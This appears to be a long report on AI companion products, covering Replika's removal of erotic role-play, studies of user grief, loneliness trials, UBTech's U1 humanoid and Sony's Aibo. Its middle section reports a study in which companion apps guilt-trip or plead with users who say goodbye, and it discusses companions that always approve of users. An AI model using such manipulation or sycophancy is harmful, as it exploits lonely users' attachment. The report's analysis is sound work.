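The regulator suspended its block in June 2023 on several conditions, which Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) lists. Luka had to show Italian users a new privacy policy, ask their age and stop rejected children from immediately entering a different date of birth. It made them wait 24 hours, using the account and a browser cookie to enforce this, so a child could presumably try again the next day. For Italy, Luka proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content. Paying by card would serve as a further age check.

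In April 2025 the Italian regulator, Garante privacy, fined Luka €5 million. According to *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, the regulator found that until the 2023 order Luka had identified no legal basis for handling users' data and had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks Luka had since added were still deficient in several respects. The regulator also opened an inquiry into how Luka trains its model. Luka has challenged the fine in court. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) states that Italy still bans the app, but this seems to conflict with the regulator's own record of conditionally lifting the block.

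Replika was still on sale in December 2026. The product listing *Replika AI Companion* shows paid plans at $79.99 and $89.99 a year. In July 2026, ATV's *АИ пријатељи* reported that the company claimed more than 42 million users and still advertised its companions as suitable for falling in love. The same month, in *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling*, Marigold and Logel (2026) described how Marigold, a relationship researcher, subscribed and chatted for several weeks with a companion called Nate.

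### How users took the change

For the working paper, De Freitas's team collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the removal, the forums averaged about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards they averaged 141 negative and 60 positive.

People were also posting four times as much, so the share of negative posts is a fairer measure, and it rose by 11 percentage points. Over the same weeks of 2022 it had fallen by one point, and after a different Replika update in June 2023 it fell by four. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to the season or to users' dislike of updates in general.

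The team published a larger version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, with 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. Harvard Gazette reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika, and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT after OpenAI's August 2025 launch of GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. Both versions of the study found a clear rise for Replika, but its exact size is uncertain. The published figure is more than twice the one in the working paper, perhaps because the team classified the posts differently.

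According to Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak*, Replika's users mostly expressed sadness, while ChatGPT's were more often angry. Many ChatGPT users had lost a working tool as well as a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, found both kinds of loss in 1,482 posts from people campaigning to keep GPT-4o, the older model.

De Freitas and his colleagues think the important loss was the companion's identity. Users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". To check this, two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. They agreed that 65 did express sadness, 60 tied it to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether.

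Posts that mentioned mental-health problems, with phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts increased fivefold but remained below 1%. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

Forum posts can't establish what caused the grief, so the team also ran an experiment with 320 people who used companion apps. Each imagined that the company had just updated their companion. In one version it behaved as before, and in the other it had turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of the participants also read that they could go back to the original. They then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale of 100 points:

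| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The belief that the companion had become a different individual statistically accounted for most of the difference between the cold and unchanged versions. The option to go back to the earlier version reduced mourning by 12 points, but people still mourned far more than when the companion had not changed. When it had not changed, offering the option made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change.

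In another experiment with 302 users, the update improved the companion. Users' mourning scored 21 when the companion understood language better, against 14 when it hadn't changed. The score was 40 when the companion could now love 600 other users at the same time. Makers of companion robots may find the first result more worrying, because a user like Ruth could feel some loss after one of ElliQ's frequent updates even if it only made the robot better at listening.

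These updates were imagined, and people are not very good at predicting their own grief. The surveys of Replika's users have a different weakness, because the team recruited respondents from the product's fan communities. In one survey, 120 users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite car, app or game character, but less than a pet. In another, users rated their relationship with Replika as closer than one with a close friend, but less close than one with a close relative. Casual users would probably give lower ratings.

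Later research suggests that Replika was not a special case. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines 30 occasions on which companies changed or interrupted AI companions. According to the summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), users' posts immediately showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicide-related language. Several of these reactions were worse when companies gave users little help with the transition.

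### What each side could fairly claim

The users had two separate complaints. The first was that removing erotic role-play was paternalistic, because adults may choose what to do in private with a program that has no body and cannot be hurt, and that it took away something they had paid for. The second was that the way Luka removed it did harm. Some subscribers felt that a romantic partner had rejected them overnight. Somebody could accept that Luka should drop erotic role-play and still think it should have given months of notice.

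The regulator was mainly concerned about children, but it also mentioned emotionally fragile people, whom a companion might draw in at a bad time. Not all users wanted more sexual content, and the regulator noted that reviews in both main app stores complained of sexually inappropriate remarks from Replika. Luka told the regulator that it was building a trust and safety programme to keep the chatbot out of offensive or harmful conversations.

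The two sides were mostly talking about different people. The users' first complaint depends on whether age checks work. If the company can tell adults from children, a ban for everyone is hard to justify on children's behalf, because taking erotic role-play away from a 50-year-old does nothing for a child. But Luka could not tell them apart in February 2023, and two years later the regulator still found its checks deficient. When the checks don't work, it seems fairer for adults to lose a feature than for children to come across it.

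The argument about fragile adults is weaker, because the removal itself hurt some of them. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that this measures people's language and is not a clinical assessment. It is still evidence that a sudden restriction can endanger the people it is supposed to protect.

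Luka could have avoided much of this by doing in February what it did in March, when it stopped offering the feature to new users and let existing users keep it. But some existing users were probably children, and a company that has just learned this can't reasonably leave the feature on for months while it writes a gentle announcement. Luka could still have switched the feature off for a few days and then restored it to people who proved their age.

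### Does restriction protect adults?

A maker might still restrict a companion for the adult user's own good, on the theory that intimate conversation makes people lonelier or more dependent. In the largest relevant trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

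The evidence that intimacy was the problem is mixed. People with personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to compulsive use. Among people who talked to it for longer each day, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. The more expressive voice did no obvious harm either. For the same amount of use, people who had it were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed.

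Time spent with the chatbot was the clearest warning sign, as people who used it more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. But nobody assigned them to use it more, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. In exploratory analyses, dependence was also higher among people who had already used companion apps and among older participants, which matters for products like ElliQ.

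On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Because every group used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Participants used it for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the personal topics were things like gratitude, so their use was very different from a romance with Nate.

Trials published since then have included comparison groups without a companion:

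- SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment from the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 new students. For two weeks, some texted another first-year student, some chatted with a highly supportive AI companion and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely.
- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10) and met more people face to face. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to AI.
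- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved the more habit-forming of the two.

The second trial fits especially poorly with the theory that intimate content is to blame, because 84% of its participants used AI mostly for productivity. During the two weeks without AI, they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. A companion could also replace this kind of contact by reminding someone of a recipe she used to phone her sister for.

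The harm may also fall mostly on people with few friends. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) covers a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, another companion app. Heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with small offline social networks. This is a correlation, and people may have turned to the app because they were already unhappy.

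None of these studies compared adults who had erotic role-play with adults who did not, so there is no good evidence that removing it makes them less lonely or dependent. The evidence better supports limiting how long people use a companion and how strongly it pressures them to stay.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

Some companion apps plead with adults who want to leave, much as Miko 3 did with children. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played a human user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". It did this 200 times with each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

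| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also implied that they would suffer, hinted that they had news, or wrote as though they were physically holding the user back. Each conversation was new and only four exchanges long, so these tactics did not require a long relationship with the user.

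Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes go beyond profit. It sold no premium extras at the time, while the other five apps made more money if people stayed. One exception among six can't prove that the business model is the cause, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without pleading. Some of the pleading may not be deliberate. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) suggest that models trained to win approval in brief conversations may learn to exploit people's need for connection.

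De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When Jessie wished them a peaceful day, they sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. "I exist solely for you" was the least effective of the five tactics, with an average of 0.93 more messages.

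Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite about it. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would give up the app.

The extra time was short, averaging between 26 and 82 seconds depending on the tactic. Many users never see these replies because they close the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye, but the share exceeded half in some of the longest ones. The most attached users are therefore the most likely to be told that their companion will miss them.

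At the time of this audit, two years after Luka removed erotic role-play in the name of safety, its companion was still pressing nearly a third of departing users to stay. A rule against guilt-tripping people for leaving would not have taken away anything adults wanted, and it would have been a fair test of the slogan about caring.

### Letting only adults change the filter

Sexual content can also be a setting that only adults may change, as it is on CODE27, a device with an animated 3D character that talks to its owner. CODE27's *Terms of Use* (2025) allow accounts from age 13, with a parent's consent for users under 18. Content filters are on by default for minors, who may not adjust them or open mature categories. The terms imply that adults may do both, but do not list what adults can unlock.

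Adults can choose a racier companion, but they cannot change some of its rules. Nobody may bypass the safety filters, and the company monitors every user's conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, as a California law requires. If it detects them, the device offers crisis contacts and may interrupt the conversation.

CODE27's maker also promises to notify owners before it installs new features and to let them choose a convenient time. Replika's users had no such promise in 2023. But CODE27 owners can only postpone the change, and the company warns that some features may stop working without the latest software. The device also can't easily tell who is speaking, so if a father relaxes the filter, it may still be relaxed when his daughter uses the device.

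OpenAI has had trouble with the same idea on a much larger scale. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "erotica for verified adults" on ChatGPT, saying the company should treat adult users like adults. OpenAI planned to launch it in early 2026. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's advisers feared compulsive use and emotional attachment. OpenAI's age-prediction system was also mistaking minors for adults 12% of the time.

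At that rate, 120 of every 1,000 teenagers would get through. OpenAI could make the system stricter, but then it would turn away more adults. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT had misclassified them as teenagers.

In March 2026 OpenAI put the feature on indefinite hold. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that the company said it was focusing on other products instead, and that investors had also been worried. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found in September that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied. UBTech avoids the problem by refusing to market its U1 humanoid as a romantic partner.

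Stronger proof of age would make adult-only settings more reliable. But requiring a bank card would exclude some adults as well as most children, and requiring a passport scan would tie users' real names to their sexual conversations.

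## UBTech's U1: a humanoid companion that owners cannot reprogram

UBTech's U1 is a life-size humanoid with silicone skin. The company sells it only to adults and does not let them program new behaviours into it. The Shenzhen company, which also builds factory robots, opened pre-sales on 2 June 2026 and launched the robot on 30 June under a new consumer brand, UWORLD.

### Three versions, one of which walks

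The versions differ so much that a general description of "the U1" can mislead. The prices below come from 澎湃新闻's *跌超10%，优必选回应仿生机器人伦理争议* (2026), and the details of what each body can do from 鍾, in *99萬機器人「伴侶」續航撐不過一晚？*

| Version | Price in yuan | Body | Main market |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | 119,800 | Upper half only | Homes |
| U1 Pro | 169,800 (about US$25,000) | Full body, cannot walk | Homes |
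| U1 Ultra | 880,000 (female) or 990,000 (male) | Full body, walks | Businesses |

Few households, then, will ever own the U1 that can cross a flat floor. UBTech's website, as 鍾 reported, gives the Pro 24 active degrees of freedom and 64 passive ones, although several outlets wrote that the robot has 88 servo joints. An active degree of freedom has a motor, while a passive one presumably moves only when somebody moves it. Jiao Jichao, a UBTech vice-president, told Science and Technology Daily (2026) that servos drive 19 degrees of freedom in the head alone. If that is also true of the Pro, only about five active ones remain below the neck. The website says the Pro can hug, lean, sit and lie down, but its owner may have to position its limbs first.

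None of the versions does housework. A Pro could remind Ruth to drink a glass of water, but it could not bring her one. It also could not take away her walking frame, so most of the dangers of letting a language model plan a robot's movements don't arise. But it weighs 35 to 42 kg, enough to hurt her if it toppled.

The U1's battery lasts two to four hours. UBTech calls this normal for a full-size humanoid. The trade site RFID World (2026) objects that this compares the U1 with factory robots, which can have high-power charging stations beside the production line.

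### What "care" means in the U1

The launch release, UBTECH (2026), describes a "proactive care engine" that lets the robot respond to its surroundings without a wake word. A memory system is meant to carry the relationship from one conversation to the next. The release lists elder care and psychological support among the robot's uses, but it names no goals like ElliQ's, such as keeping the user hydrated or in touch with friends. Care here seems to mean paying attention and responding to the user's mood.

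According to Chang, the emotional AI runs on a Rockchip RK3588 processor inside the robot, and user data stays on the device. That processor can't run the whole system UBTech advertises. The company describes a "fast-and-slow brain", in which a fast component reacts within half a second and a slower one reasons with models of hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model. Even when heavily compressed, to four bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, and the RK3588 supports at most 32.

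The slower part therefore almost certainly runs on computers elsewhere, and UBTech promises "minimal cloud dependency" rather than none. The company could keep Ruth's memories on the robot and still send out what she has just said to get an answer. A buyer who had heard only that the AI was local might not expect that. UBTech could also change how the robot reasons without touching anything in Ruth's house.

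### From 13,361 orders to about 2,000 robots

By launch day UBTech had 13,361 orders, more than 12 times the 1,079 full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. But an order required only a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan, less than 2% of the price of a Pro, and buyers paid it before UBTech had published the full prices.

Deliveries began in September, though early accounts conflicted. On 28 September, after reports that the Pro had been delayed to 30 November, National Business Daily (2026) contacted UBTech's shop on the retail site JD.com. Staff replied that the robot was still on pre-sale and that none had shipped. UBTech told the newspaper that the reports were wrong and that it was already shipping in batches, in the order customers had booked. HK01's *全球首款全尺寸超仿生機械人售價¥17萬 主打情感陪伴模樣可定製* (2026) later dated the first deliveries to 16 September. The shop and UBTech could both have been honest if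 the first batch went to customers who hadn't ordered through JD.com.

UBTech had pledged to deliver at least 10,000 robots in 2026, but its founder and chief executive, Zhou Jian, acknowledged in September that it might deliver only 1,500 to 2,000, or 11% to 15% of the orders. The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities* reports these figures and lists two Chinese car-dealership groups and a South Korean robot park among the first customers. Geekweek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie*, citing the Chinese outlet TMTPost, reports that businesses mostly use the robots for presentations and to greet and attract customers.

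UBTech blames production limits. The economist Pan Helin told The Standard's sister paper that weak demand and poor-quality pre-orders were more likely causes. UBTech could settle the matter by publishing how many people paid the balance after the deposit, but it had not done so when TMTPost published its report.

Many of the early robots are in showrooms, so there is little evidence of whether one is good company after months at home. The Standard reports complaints about stiff expressions, slow reactions and short battery life, but most of the opinions in the press come from exhibitions and the launch broadcast. At an internet fair in Wuzhen in November, one visitor thought the skin and expressions were just like a person's and the price acceptable, and another said they would consider buying one in old age. Others found it expensive and underdeveloped.

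### What owners can and cannot change

UBTech lets owners change a good deal about how the U1 looks and talks. *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思* (顾, 2026) reports that in July, staff at the JD.com shop said buyers could customise only hair, clothes and make-up. By November, exhibition staff were offering to copy a particular person's appearance for an extra fee, if that person gave permission. Owners adjust the personality less directly, by talking to the robot, which is supposed to develop the character that best fits their preferences. Buyers could start this process in UBTech's app before the body arrived.

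The Free Press Journal reports that users cannot freely program new behaviours or functions into the U1, because UBTech deliberately restricts the robot to communication and companionship. This account of the ban on secondary development is second-hand and quotes no contract. UBTech may have forbidden modification in its terms of sale, or it may only have released no programming tools. An owner who broke a contract could lose the warranty or the service, whereas one who got round a missing tool might face no penalty. Buyers would need to see the terms of sale before paying.

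Owners also appear unable to change some of UBTech's other rules. The company told 許 (2026, *【ＡＩ】AI虛擬伴侶集體下架引發「賽博失戀」，優必選(09880)強調超仿生機器人定位獲國家提倡認可*) that only people aged 18 or over may buy or use the robot, and that it had set content limits, which it did not describe. After every two hours of continuous use, the robot reminds users that an AI is generating the conversation and that they should watch the time. The app shows a similar warning.

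A reminder about time is sensible, since heavy use was the clearest warning sign in the MIT and OpenAI trial. But someone could spend an hour and fifty minutes with a U1 every evening and never hear the reminder. On battery power, the robot could give it only once or twice before shutting down, so battery life would limit use more strictly than the rule does.

Owners can refuse a conversation with the U1 more easily than they can return the robot. Shop staff told 顾 that buyers cannot return a U1 without a reason once UBTech has shipped it, because it is custom-made. ElliQ's customers can cancel and send the robot back, and the philosophers Draper and Sorell propose that care robots start with a trial period. A U1 buyer who finds in the first week that she dislikes one of the locked rules has already paid as much as she would for a car.

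### A loyal robot and its maker

UBTech chose "Love is eternal" as the theme of the launch. Zhou has described a companion that "won't tell you that you're annoying" and will stay with users whatever they are doing, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Lifelike Emotional Companion Bots Go on Sale*. Others have described this loyalty almost as a promise. One social media user, quoted in ThePrint's *Chinese firm launches ultra-realistic humanoid robots for companionship* (2026), thought a companion that would never betray or abandon its owner was worth the money. An essay in the Economic Observer (2026) more critically describes the attraction as a partner that will not leave, resist or make demands however its owner treats it.

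Loyalty between friends is valuable partly because either of them could leave, but the U1 Pro can't leave its owner. If a robot can be loyal at all, it is probably in the way a lawyer is, by keeping a client's secrets and not working for the other side. A robot could behave like that, but only its maker can guarantee it, because the maker decides what the software does with the secrets.

UBTech says that users own their data and control hardware safeguards for privacy. Science and Technology Daily reports that the company trains the robot's facial expressions on simulated people instead of collecting large amounts of data from customers' homes. An outside engineer could check claims like these, for instance by recording what the robot sends over Wi-Fi during a conversation. Owners have a strong interest in allowing such checks, and a ban on altering the software need not prevent them.

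Nobody can check in advance what UBTech will change. The company said it was planning stronger measures against dependence and would keep refining them in future versions. These may well be good for users. But suppose an update makes the robot end conversations earlier and encourage its owner to see other people. UBTech would be acting out of care, but it would also be breaking the promise that sold the robot, which was that the companion would always stay. The owner might feel, as Replika's users did, that their partner had turned cold overnight.

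It is also unclear whom the robot should be loyal to when the owner and the user are different people. If Anna buys a U1 for her mother, Ruth, and Ruth confides in it, a robot loyal to its owner would tell Anna what Ruth said, but one loyal to its user would not.

### Is constant approval care?

Bai Huiren, who teaches philosophy at Zhejiang University, told 顾 that if many people form close relationships with companion robots, they could easily come to see compliance as the ideal of intimacy. They would avoid arguments and misunderstandings, but could lose the ability to deal with differences in real relationships. The U1 is too new for anyone to have tested this prediction. Practice with a patient machine might also make human company easier for people who are tired of being criticised.

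The case for approval is strongest when criticism would not help the person. PARO's designers were right not to make it cry out when a person with dementia hits it. A lonely man who has told the same story four times today gains nothing from being told that he is boring.

But accepting a person is different from agreeing with everything they say. The psychologist Carl Rogers wanted therapists to show clients "unconditional positive regard", by which he meant accepting them as people, not necessarily approving of whatever they did. If Ruth says that she has stopped taking her heart drug and that Anna is cruel to nag her about it, a robot that always approves would take her side on both points. One that cared about her could stay just as warm, ask whether the pills still make her dizzy, and suggest telling the doctor. Zhou's line about never calling the user annoying is compatible with either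 robot, but Chinese rules in force since July 2026 prohibit the robot that always approves, because they bar services from pandering excessively to users.

A tester could find out fairly easily which of the two UBTech has built by telling a U1 about a series of bad decisions, some trivial and some dangerous, and counting how often it agreed. The test would need to include long conversations, because that is where Kumma's rules failed.

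### "Not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners"

Li and Chen reported for Reuters that within days of the launch, Chinese social media users were discussing "cyber boyfriends" and "cyber girlfriends". UBTech responded on 6 July, telling 澎湃新闻 that its robots offer emotional companionship, a direction the state encourages, and are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

UBTech had reason to be so definite, because its statement is also an argument for keeping the U1 on sale. The company's share price fell by more than 9% on 2 July, rose 17.6% the next day and fell 10% on 6 July. Later that month, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew or suspended their virtual boyfriends and girlfriends to comply with the new rules. When 許 asked whether the U1 would also be withdrawn or suspended, UBTech repeated the statement almost word for word.

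At the launch, UBTech's main examples of uses for the U1 were reception work, company for older people and psychological support. According to the Economic Observer, the company required the female version's design to take account of the waist-to-hip ratio and the male version to show its abdominal muscles, which none of these uses requires. The male robot wears a black suit and gold-rimmed glasses. Bai points out that pets and plants give steady emotional support without looking human.

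Zhou's remarks also leave some room for romantic or sexual use. He told the business outlet LatePost that UBTech did not want to "simply make a sex robot", and that in 10 or 20 years the next generation might fall in love with humanoids. The word "simply" is weak evidence because it is a translation, and RFID World reports that the company denies any sexual function or design. Still, the launch theme more or less invited buyers to fall in love with the U1.

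Calling the robot a companion doesn't settle how it should treat the buyer. ElliQ deflects "I love you" with a prepared response. UBTech has publicly described what the U1 is not, so a family can't tell from its statements how the U1 would reply.

### What the industry asked for in July

On 4 July two industry bodies, the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation, published an initiative on robots for emotional companionship. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) links it to the attention the U1 was getting. Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal* covers a proposal from the federation's robot branch that also mentions recent launches of "super-bionic" humanoids.

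According to the news agency ET Net (2026), companies were asked to build safety and ethics into design, development, advertising and use, protect personal information, control quality and guard against physical injury to users. RFID World, a weaker source because its article is a repost, adds that companies should not use sexually suggestive marketing or advertise a robot as a replacement for human company, and that a companion robot may only supplement real relationships.

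UBTech fully endorsed the initiative the same day and said it would apply it at every stage from research to sales. The clearest step it cited was an ethics committee, with Yan Jianguo, a legal scholar and member of China's national legislature, as chief expert of its legal advisory panel. Science and Technology Daily reports that outside experts are to review the technology and products independently.

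UBTech announced the committee four days before the initiative, so the committee cannot have been a response to it. The company began taking deposits before the committee existed. 顾 calls the committee hasty, noting that UBTech had started recruiting outside advisers only a week before the launch. UBTech replies that it has been building up its ethics governance since 2023. Both may be right, but a committee formed after thousands of people have ordered a finished design has few options left. The committee would be more convincing if UBTech published one change the committee had demanded or one feature it had turned down.

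The adult-only rule and the two-hour reminder are more concrete, and a buyer can verify both. UBTech presents them as meeting legal requirements. The law is less likely to require what the initiative calls for in advertising, and "Love is eternal" would be a good first line to reconsider.

### A competitor's warning

The day before the initiative, Li Qingdu, founder and chief executive of the Shanghai robot maker DroidUp, warned about emotional companionship robots for adults. He told Hu (2026), in *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*, that the field looks commercially promising but can raise complicated ethical issues, and that it carries many risks and controversies in China. He said companies are tempted because large language models have made it easier to sell a robot that talks than one that washes dishes.

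DroidUp's lifelike humanoid, Moya, is mainly for business customers, who use it for high-end reception, healthcare companionship, education and entertainment. Li said it had more than 1,000 orders. He has an obvious interest in describing a rival's market as risky, and healthcare companionship also involves emotional attachment. Still, selling to institutions removes part of the problem, because a hotel guest talks to a robot receptionist for a few minutes with staff nearby, while the owner of a U1 may be alone with it every night. The first named customers for the U1 suggest that UBTech is, for now, doing much the same business as DroidUp.

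### Robots modelled on particular people

At the launch, UBTech said it would donate 100 customised U1s in 2026. The robots would "recreate designated individuals" by reconstructing a person's face in 3D and copying their voice, and would provide long-term companionship and psychological support. The intended recipients include older adults living alone, families in difficulty and children growing up apart from one or both parents.

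The Indian Express' *UBTech brings companion robots closer to consumers with new U1 humanoid series* notes that this could raise questions of privacy, consent and long-term psychological effects. Consent is simplest when the person the robot is modelled on is alive and well informed, such as a father working in another city. Even then, somebody has to decide what happens if he later changes his mind, when his daughter may have had the robot for a year. A dead person cannot give the permission that UBTech's exhibition staff ask for, and the launch release does not explain who could give it instead.

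The plan for children also conflicts with UBTech's own rules. Three weeks after announcing it, the company said the robot was for adults to buy and use. China's new rules also bar services from offering minors virtual relatives. UBTech will have to drop children from its list of recipients unless the donated robots are an exception it has yet to explain.

For an adult, the hardest problem may be who controls what the copy says. Suppose Ruth receives a U1 with her late husband's face and voice. When it tells her to take her heart drug, she may obey because he seems to be asking, which gives UBTech's software an authority that no tabletop robot has. If an update changes the robot's manner, she could feel that she has lost him again. Unlike a recording of him, the robot would also say things he never said or agreed to.

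### Reasons to keep the robot closed

UBTech's closed design protects users as well as the company. If any owner could install new behaviours, a son could make his mother's U1 report her visitors to him or pester her about her will, in a voice she trusts. The robot is also heavy, and software that moved it in ways UBTech had not tested could injure someone leaning on it.

Keeping the U1 closed also serves UBTech more directly. The company has told regulators, investors and the public that the U1 is not a sexual partner, and a popular modification could undermine that claim within a week. A closed system also gives UBTech control over future sales. It says it is becoming a "platform company", and a company that controls what can run on its platform can charge for it. UBTech has not announced paid extras for the U1's behaviour, but it already charges for a custom face.

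Owners can reply that they have paid up to 990,000 yuan for a robot they may not repair or adapt. Third-party software got one owner's Vector working again, but the owner of a U1 that failed in the same way could not use such a fix. Some changes are also too specific for any maker to anticipate. Ruth might need the robot to speak more slowly, or never to mention her sister.

The protective reasons for blocking reprogramming apply mostly to adding behaviours, and are much weaker when an owner or user wants the robot to do less, such as stop starting conversations, forget a particular day or keep its arms still. A relative could still use such changes to silence a robot that someone relied on, but they don't turn it into an informer or a sexual partner. UBTech could keep new code out and still give the person in the room a control for each of these restrictions.

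China may require humanoid robots to have a switch that turns off their emotional mode. In December 2026 its industry ministry proposed developing a national standard under which users could do this with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional* (2026). Because the U1's main function is emotional companionship, someone would first have to decide what the robot should still do with that mode off.

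## Aibo and Moxie: owners who took over the robot's software

Before the first U1 shipped, UBTech had closed it to programs written by owners. Two earlier companion robots ended up more open than their makers had planned. In 2001, Sony tried to stop a hobbyist from giving its robot dog, Aibo, new behaviours, but backed down within a month. Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, let families run the software themselves because the company was going out of business.

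### A dancing dog and a copyright letter

Sony designed Aibo so that people would become attached to it. The name means "companion" or "partner" in Japanese, and each dog developed a personality that depended on how its owner treated it. Extra software from Sony cost about $150 a title, and a $500 program called Master Studio let owners customise the dog. Scientific American's *Teaching Robot Dogs New Tricks* describes how a hobbyist known as AiboPet gave away programs that went further, letting owners make the dog dance and speak, send it wireless commands and see through its camera. AiboPet's programs didn't work without Sony's hardware and software.

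On 26 October 2001, Sony's American robot division wrote to AiboPet, demanding that he take down all software based on Sony's code. The division said his site copied and distributed Sony's programs, according to the South China Morning Post. It also complained that the site provided "the means to circumvent the copy protection protocol" of the Memory Stick, the removable card that held Aibo's software. Schoen quoted that passage in a mailing-list message headed "Re: aibopet.com".

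Sony's complaints were about copying and digital locks, not whether the new behaviours were good for anyone. The American Prospect reported that hobbyists had made Aibo dance to Madonna and turned it into a small surveillance camera. Sony's argument applied equally to both uses, though the difference between them would matter a great deal in a care robot.

### How a law about locks came to cover a dog's behaviour

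Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, makes it unlawful to get around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted digital work. Separate provisions ban making or distributing tools for doing so, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains in *Unintended Consequences* (2003).

Aibo's software was copyrighted, and Sony had encrypted it. To write compatible programs, AiboPet had to learn how Sony's software worked, which meant breaking the encryption. If Sony had left the software unencrypted, he would probably have been within the law, because courts had already let programmers make games compatible with Nintendo and Sega consoles.

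EFF gives a simpler example of the same effect. Disney's *Tarzan* DVD stopped viewers from fast-forwarding through the commercials, and getting around the block would be unlawful under section 1201, even though nobody holds a copyright in making people watch commercials. When a company puts a rule behind a digital lock, the law that protects the lock also protects the rule, and the same is true of a robot's care rules.

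Scientific American overstated the case when it wrote that AiboPet's actions had made him a criminal. The DMCA's criminal penalties apply to people who break copy protection wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and he made no money. According to the magazine, he also never released his decryption program, though Sony claimed in its letter that his site explained how to get past the copy protection. Slides from *CHALLENGING INNOVATIONS*, a 2002 USENIX conference talk, suggest that he might have had a defence under section 1201(g), the exception for encryption research. He took the programs down immediately, so no court had to decide the matter.

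### Sony changes its mind

Thousands of Aibo owners joined a boycott of Sony products. Many were the company's best customers, who owned several dogs and bought each new program as it came out. By 23 November, Sony had agreed to let AiboPet put most of his programs back, although it kept the right to object again. In return, AiboPet allowed Sony to adapt and sell his work.

The following year Sony released a free development kit called OPEN-R, which Neowin's *Sony Loosens Leash on AIBO Robot Dog* called an about-face. Owners could now program the dog's movements in C++ and swap programs on a Sony website. They could distribute their work freely but not use it commercially, according to Sony's Q&A about the kit. The kit needed its own programming stick and did not work with the one that held AIBO MIND, Sony's ready-made personality for the dog. Owners could therefore write their own software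 from scratch but could not use the kit to edit AIBO MIND.

Sony has kept a similar division in its newer aibo. A free web-based tool lets owners program the dog's actions, "although not its emotions, character, or moods", according to eeNews Europe.

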